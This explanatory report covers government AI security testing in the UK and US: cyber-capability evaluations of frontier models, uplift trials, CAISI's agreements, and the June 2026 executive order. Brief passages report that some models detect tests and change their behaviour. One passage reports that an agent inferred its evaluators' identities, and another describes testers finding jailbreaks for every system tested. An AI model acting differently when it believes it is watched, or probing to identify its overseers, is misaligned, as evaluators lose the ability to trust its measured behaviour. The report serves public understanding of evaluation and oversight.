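# Government AI security programmes, independent model evaluation and the making of regulatory standards

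## What is independent AI evaluation, and why does it matter to national security?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections against misuse hold. Developers run these tests themselves before releasing a model. An evaluation is independent when someone other than the developer runs it and interprets the results. The evaluator is usually a private research organisation or, since 2023, a government institute. Most of this work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Much of it tests whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers mostly give outside testers access by voluntary agreement.

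### How one evaluation works

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the model must find a weakness in a computer system and exploit it to retrieve a hidden "flag". The testers also told the model to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so this budget limited how long it could work.

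Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It took over the whole simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The success rate of 3 in 10 is imprecise because ten runs is a small sample. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The rate also depends on the token budget. In separate work on its hacking tasks, UK AISI found that models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached its limit. A tester with a smaller budget would have reported a weaker model. An attacker who can make ten attempts, however, needs only one to work. Failed attempts carried no penalty in the simulation, but on a real network they might raise the alarm.

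The network was also an easy target, with no defenders and little defensive software. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, has published guidance for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes external validity, which is whether a test's results hold in real conditions, from construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Construct validity was the problem when Mythos Preview failed another UK AISI exercise, a simulated attack on industrial control systems.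 The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls.

A score also needs a baseline, a point of comparison such as the performance of human experts on the same tasks. Without one, nobody can tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. A "testing baseline" is something different, a shared minimum for how testers run, report or judge a test.

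Tests like these quickly become too easy. UK AISI built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and reported the first results on 1 December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. An older OpenAI model never managed it. Because of a configuration mistake, the models started further inside the network than the testers intended, which made it easier to break. The institute still described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Better tools or a larger budget might have improved the models' performance.

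### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The hacking exercises test a model's capability. Testers often run them with the model's safeguards switched off, because a refusal can look like inability. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals and filters, that stop a model from helping with harmful requests.

Assessing some dangers requires measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. This takes a trial with human subjects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tasks and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices did physical laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus. The models did not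 help them, according to the summary *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*. A large gain in answering questions therefore does not necessarily carry over to laboratory work. However, the models in that trial date from mid-2025, and current ones are much stronger.

A behaviour test (often called a "propensity" test by specialists) measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, such as whether it lies or takes steps that nobody authorised. In April 2026 UK AISI described its work on methods for understanding when and why models sometimes act against their users' intentions. The main difficulty is that a model may recognise the test and behave well because of it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) noted that some models can already tell tests from real use and change their behaviour to match. It is also hard to hide the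 details of a test from a model. When UK AISI put an open-source AI agent in a closed test environment, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the engineers' initial countermeasures.

Researchers disagree about how much this undermines the results. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe no one is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, thought it was hard to learn much beyond the tested setting, but saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

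In a safeguard test, testers attack a model's protections. UK AISI's specialists look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Capability results mean little to the public without safeguard results, because the same model poses a different risk with strong safeguards than without them.

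### Who runs the test

A developer can see everything about its own model, including its training, every intermediate version, and its behaviour with safeguards on and off. It also has the most to lose from a bad evaluation result, which can delay a product while competitors release theirs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or approve a release early. The developer also has an incentive to find flaws before release, because an incident afterwards would do it more damage.

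A contractor's access depends on its contract with the developer and can be extensive. The developer pays the contractor, which presumably wants more work. The consulting firm Accenture, for example, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic with employee-like access, and it also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses as part of their relationship, NPR reported.

An independent private body, often a nonprofit, depends on its reputation and may take no payment from the companies it examines, but it lacks leverage over them. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. The developer can usually set the terms and might not invite an evaluator back after a harsh report.

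A government institute has no product to sell and can draw on secret intelligence. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. CAISI, officially called CAISSI since autumn 2026, is the model-testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes measurement standards. But government institutes also depend on developers for early access, and governments have interests of their own. For example, the British department behind UK AISI also wants AI to bring growth and jobs.

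Any of these outsiders might test a model without learning much about the company behind it. An audit is broader because it checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine records, interview staff and look at models that a company uses only internally. An auditor could discover that a company ran all the right tests and then ignored the results, which testing the model would not reveal.

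### Why security agencies care

Cyberattack is the most immediate concern. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design of Zero Energy, and its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, publicly cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that he still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. He based this estimate on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. A private tester can measure a model against a simulated network but rarely knows how the country's real networks compare with the simulation.

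Governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but the raw materials of biological weapons occur in nature, and skill is one of the main barriers to making them, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) explains. An AI model that supplies this skill weakens that barrier. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Expertise also matters for chemical weapons, and by the end of that year UK AISI had found that models outscored PhD-level researchers on tests of biology and chemistry knowledge.

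Classified knowledge helps most in deciding what to test. A test of general virology knowledge may miss the one step that has defeated a particular hostile group, but an agency that knows the step from intelligence can test for it. Companies and outside researchers can publish little about such details without helping hostile groups. Agencies can also try models on real systems, as the British government has begun to do in its own cyber defence. Officials explain in *When AI leaves the lab* that they did so because simulations give a limited understanding of real-world use.

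Foreign models pose another difficulty because their developers may have no agreement with the government testing them. In July 2026, the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

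Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone could download and run it. Testing such a model is less useful for fixing it than for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. Haigh, citing UK AISI, estimated that openly downloadable models were four to six months behind the most advanced models and expected them to match the Astra models' hacking skills during 2027.

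### From a test to a rule

Suppose a government wanted to ban the release of any model that can take over a small company network on its own, unless the model has strong safeguards. The hacking exercise would be a natural starting point, but turning it into a working rule would take several more steps.

1. **A measurement.** The test has to measure a stated thing, with a known margin of error. Many AI evaluations fail already here: they do not make precise what they measure, as CAISI has observed.

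2. **An agreed method.** Two competent testers should get roughly the same answer, so they need to agree on the number of runs, the token budget and whether safeguards are on. In January 2026 CAISI wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge", in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on a method in July, but only for tests that a computer can grade automatically. It left hacking exercises by AI agents, safeguard tests, behaviour tests and uplift studies to other documents, and those are the tests that matter most to security agencies.

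3. **A threshold.** Somebody must decide which score triggers action. If the line were success in more than half of ten runs, Mythos Preview (3 of 10) and Kimi K3 (1 of 10) would pass, and the two strongest models that had attempted The Last Ones by July 2026 (6 and 7 of 10) would not. With a larger token budget, a model might cross the line without having changed at all. Evidence can inform this choice, but how much risk to accept is a political decision.

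4. **A law or contract that refers to the threshold.** Until a legislature, a regulator or a customer writes it into a binding text, a developer can note its score and carry on.

5. **Someone who enforces it.** That body needs the power to obtain the results and check them, and to impose a penalty.

A voluntary scheme may stop at any of these steps. Zero Energy produced a measurement and some urgent advice to British organisations, but placed no new duty on OpenAI. A scheme that stops early can still do some good, and developers have fixed flaws after government tests, but this depends on the developer's willingness to act.

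The resulting documents may be standards, guidelines, commitments or regulations, which are easy to confuse. A standard is an agreed specification, usually written by a standards body, that lets different people define, do or measure something in the same way. A guideline is advice. In October 2026, for example, NIST and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported. A commitment is a developer's promise. Six companies made one at the White House on 29 September 2026, when they signed a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes under a law, and companies can be penalised for breaking it.

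A law can make a standard compulsory by citing it, and even a guideline can gain force if courts and officials use it to judge whether someone took reasonable care. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

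## How did the United States come to test AI models through voluntary agreements?

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration, including a promise to test their models before release. Biden added a legal duty on 30 October 2023 by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can cancel. The order directed the Commerce Department to require AI companies to provide information under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government powers over private industry for national defence.

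The order applied to "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A company building one had to tell the government about its training plans and how it protected the model's weights. It also had to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour.

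Until the Commerce Department worked out a more precise definition, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 11.6 days to reach the model threshold. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was a thousand times lower, or about 17 minutes on the same cluster. The rule was easy to apply because a company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but that number is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

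Companies had to report test results, but the order gave the government no right to test the models or block a release. NIST had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance was ready, companies had to hand over whatever relevant results they had, so a company that had run no tests apparently had nothing to report.

Hands-on testing fell to the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up in November 2023 following the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would study the models' capabilities and risks and, working with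 its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding.

By autumn 2024, companies had to report their own test results and could choose to let government testers examine their models. Only the voluntary testing survived the change of president. Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His administration later complained in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order's legal powers, and the new administration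 chose to renegotiate them rather than end them.

### A new name and a new mission

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Broadband Breakfast reported that the centre would now focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. It also took on the task of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

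When the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, its daily work changed less than its language. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that CAISI would still evaluate models, make voluntary agreements with companies and help write voluntary standards. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, was more worried about whom the centre would serve. The old institute's mission included working with academics and civil society, whereas Lutnick described the new one as "industry's primary point of contact" in government. Oduro conceded that the old institute had blind spots too. NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology at the institute's founding workshop, but it became a group on safety and security.

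The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave CAISI more testing to do. It called for the centre to work with frontier developers on evaluating the national-security risks of their models, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. A slide presentation from NIST (2026) sets out related tasks from the plan:

- build national-security evaluations and keep them up to date
- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models
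- publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations
- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results "as appropriate"

These were recommendations, and only Congress could fund them. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on testing but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The plan also left CAISI without regulatory power. However, *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggested that findings from CAISI's tests could prompt new regulations, particularly if they exposed risks that existing regulators already had the power to address.

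### How the agreements work

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI also tests the safeguards themselves. A company's terms of service might forbid attempts to break safeguards, so the memoranda waive those terms for CAISI's testers, according to NIST's presentation.

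CAISI can bring in specialists from other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The taskforce was formed in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members including the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories. Some of the department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can judge whether a model's answer about such weapons is dangerously accurate. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part in the taskforce. The agreements also support testing in classified settings.

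CAISI shares its results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to improve the model's safeguards. Experts from the taskforce regularly provide feedback too. The taskforce also aims to pass findings to national-security agencies "for use in their mission space", which could cover attack as well as defence. A company that volunteers a model gets free expert advice, but it also helps the government learn what the most advanced models can do.

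CAISI has separate research agreements with private organisations such as METR, an evaluator of AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. According to NIST's presentation, such agreements give the centre access to private benchmarks (sets of test questions or tasks).

By the May announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released to the public. That is a substantial number for a small centre, but it is hard to interpret because NIST counts together tests before release, tests after release and other research, and several evaluations could concern the same model. The count also dates from the day NIST announced its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so it presumably reflects little of how those companies have cooperated since.

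### What the agreements do not require

CAISI cannot compel a developer to take part. If a company withholds a model, releases it before the testers have finished or leaves a flaw unfixed, the centre has no power to fine it or stop the release. NIST describes the changes that result from testing as "voluntary product improvements". CAISI also does not have to test every frontier model or publish its findings. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, added a voluntary process for models with advanced hacking capabilities but did not require a licence.

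Companies still have reasons to cooperate. They get expertise they could not easily buy, and a company that wants government contracts may not want to be the one that refused. They may also prefer a familiar civilian tester to the alternatives. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that OpenAI spoke to administration officials in 2026 about preserving CAISI's power, and that analysts thought companies might change their release plans if they feared delays by national-security officials. These incentives could weaken quickly, though. A developer in a close race with a competitor might be unwilling to wait a few extra weeks for testing.

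### A small budget and no permanent head

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026). The actual amount may be lower, since Congress had appropriated "up to" $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The money has to cover testing models from at least five American developers, assessing Chinese models, and working on guidelines and standards.

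Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told lawmakers in January 2026 that CAISI would benefit from extra resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsors legislation on the centre, estimated that it needs close to $100 million a year.

CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The first, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job for only days when the White House asked him to resign in April. The Hindustan Times reported that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and was director at the time of the May agreements, but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also became acting director of CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November.

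The White House had meanwhile begun to intervene in the centre's public work. Officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they finished the June executive order, and then to stop publishing its model assessments. All this presumably makes the centre a less predictable partner. A company negotiating the centre's access to an unreleased model would want to know who will be in charge there when the test results are ready, and who else will see them.

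### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

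The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same change. Under either account, the centre would formally remain part of the Commerce Department while some of its people reported to the president's staff.

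Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Political pressure could also hurt a particular company. If the officials' explanation for the April resignation is right, the centre has already lost a director over a quarrel with one developer. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter that called for secrecy and executive discretion, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

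Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because the centre was already losing influence within the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the White House published a national-security memo whose section on AI threats mentioned security officials but left out CAISI. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

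The centre never had strong independence from the president. It belongs to a department whose secretary reports to him, and Lutnick could rewrite its mission in 2025 without asking Congress. But it did have some distance from the White House, and it had NIST's reputation as a neutral measurer. By November 2026 the harm was easier to see than the benefit, since the centre had no permanent head, no new public assessments and no additional funding. Much of this predated the October plan, however, so the new reporting arrangement cannot have caused all of it. A larger budget or a strong permanent director would be good evidence for the more hopeful view.

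### No law of its own

CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop pointed out. The executive branch created it, and a future administration could presumably shrink or close it in the same way.

The bill that has made the most progress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte sponsors. Members introduced it on 18 June 2026 and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would place a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST and require the Commerce Department to appoint a director within three months. The director would have a seat in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This would give the centre some of the influence that supporters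 of moving it to the White House want, while keeping it in the Commerce Department.

The main dispute was over money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. Congress would still have to appropriate any money the bill authorised. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap of 15 on technical experts hired outside the normal civil-service rules.

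Under the bill, testing agreements with developers would stay voluntary, and the director would have no power to make or enforce rules. The director could publish evaluations of models but would not have to. The whole arrangement would expire after five years.

Under one clause of the June text, information that a company gives the centre would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This protection might persuade companies to share more, because they would be less afraid of giving evidence to a future regulator. But it could also block the route that Steptoe described, in which CAISI's findings prompt new rules. The text does not make clear whether the centre's own test results would count as information from the company if the company supplied the model. A regulator that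 wanted to act on a bad result might have to settle that question in court.

Several other proposals would give the centre a basis in law. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, according to Young's office (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The Great American AI Act, a broader draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029.

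A narrower bill from August, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require federal tests of models before release to measure how well they can do AI research on their own. Evaluators could also ask developers how much of their work AI completes without human review. Companies could still decline to take part, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

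By mid-September, none of the AI bills that the House Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte said then that a combined bill could be ready for a vote in December. The Senate Commerce Committee had postponed work on its own AI bills after members failed to agree on a package (Buchanan, *AI Legislative Status*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

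## What did the June 2026 executive order change, and should government tests be secret?

While Congress debated CAISI's future, President Trump gave part of its work to an intelligence agency. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which AI models count as exceptionally capable at hacking. The NSA is the military agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The order also invites developers to show those models to the government before sharing them with outside partners. CAISI kept its own testing agreements, so the United States now had two testing channels, one of them classified.

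Press reports attributed the change to Anthropic's Mythos. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, models like Mythos that could carry out cyberattacks had severely disrupted the administration's hands-off approach to AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that Anthropic had at first kept Mythos from the public and let a limited group of companies and organisations use it to look for security flaws. The order makes a similar staged release government policy, with officials helping to choose who gets early access.

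Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand. He said he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) told its clients that the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order allows 30, and the two-month reduction matters to a developer racing a competitor. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the industry had otherwise won little, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

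### What section 3 sets up

The order is titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, 60 days to create a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

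The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that passes a certain threshold on the classified tests. A company could check its model against Biden's computing threshold itself, but under Trump's order it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at cyberattacks would not qualify.

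The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. NIST's director has a consulting role in designing the process but is not on that list. The order is loosely drafted here, so "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both.

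Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release could come well before the public launch, and the order does not set a length for the partner stage. Several news reports incorrectly described the period as 30 days before public release.

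Developers can also work with the government to choose the partners. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for who qualifies as a partner. Section 2 suggests some candidates, since it directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

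Under the order, section 3 cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws.

### How a developer would go through the process

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027.

1. During training, its engineers notice that the model finds software flaws that its predecessor missed. The company asks the government whether the model is covered. It may have no way to know in advance because the criteria are classified, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned.

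2. Government testers run the classified tests and the NSA director decides. The company will presumably learn how its model scored, but employees without security clearance might not, as Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, pointed out. Those employees could include the engineers who would have to fix a problem.

3. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access from 30 January. The two sides first have to agree on how officials will protect the model from theft, leaks and disloyal insiders. Under the May draft, access could have begun on 1 December. Under the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, it would have begun on 15 February.

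4. The company and the government choose the partners. An electricity company on the list could use the model to find holes in its own systems before criminals have anything as good. A competitor left off the list would have to wait.

5. On 1 March the partners get the model. The company can release it to the public whenever it likes, without a permit. Even if the testers have found something alarming, the order does not let them extend the 30 days or insist on a fix.

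The company could also refuse to take part at any stage, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. In deciding whether to refuse, though, its lawyers would probably consider what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The government let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. This account comes from a letter that five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) sent to the administration on 3 August. They wrote that officials had at first cited an undisclosed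 security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak.

On 26 June OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration. Neither case depended on the voluntary framework, which did not exist yet. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer instead described a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

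This is why some critics do not accept the word "voluntary". Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it the "functional equivalent" of one. Legally, those descriptions go too far, because a licensing system requires permission for each release and here a company can release a model without asking anyone. But a company that has watched the government take a competitor's products off the market for 18 days has a strong reason to cooperate. The senators evidently suspected that officials were using this leverage, because they asked what legal authority the administration had to request changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls.

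Ropes & Gray expected developers to face slower pressure to participate. If most large developers take part, participation could become a measure of reasonable care, as a guideline can.

### A framework that only the companies could see

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, White House staff went through it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three people familiar with the discussions who said the White House did not plan to publish it. The order does not require publication, and officials declined to give a reason for withholding the framework.

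Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). According to Semafor, people familiar with the matter told Politico that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost software. Axios could not establish who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could become one, which matters for the British institute because it often tests American models before release.

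The order provides for access to covered models from developers who agree to it, but the NSA seemed to want more. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August on the agency's part in the new programme, and its deputy director did not say which companies had joined. The agency may have an innocent reason for wanting "all" models, since it cannot tell which ones pass its threshold without testing some that do not. Access to all models would still give a spy agency many commercial products that pose no particular danger.

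In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive", CBS News reported. His statement is good evidence that at least one leading developer used the process, but it does not show whether the NSA designated Astra as covered, how long the government had the model or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

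Pressure to release the framework grew that month. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the document and the legal reasoning behind it. Gold also reported that the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source AI companies out of its discussions. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October.

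### What CAISI stopped publishing, and when

A week after the order, news broke that the White House had also restricted CAISI's public work. The dates explain most of the apparent contradictions between later accounts of this halt.

- **9 June:** The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. CAISI went on testing models internally.
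- **17 July:** The centre published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI (2026) had finished the work on 8 July.
- **23 July:** UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. They updated it on 12 August, which may be why some accounts place it in August.
- **16 October:** NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices for handling escaped AI agents, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) noted. CAISI helped to write it.
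- **8 November:** The centre "has stopped publishing its research", according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

The halt therefore applied to public assessments of models, and it was incomplete. CAISI published none for about six weeks after the order, then two in one week, and apparently no new ones between 23 July and AP's report in November. AP's wording is a little too broad, because testing and work on guidelines continued throughout. In late November the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still showed the July report on GLM-5.2 under "News and Updates", but the page is not a complete record because it left out the later report on Kimi K3.

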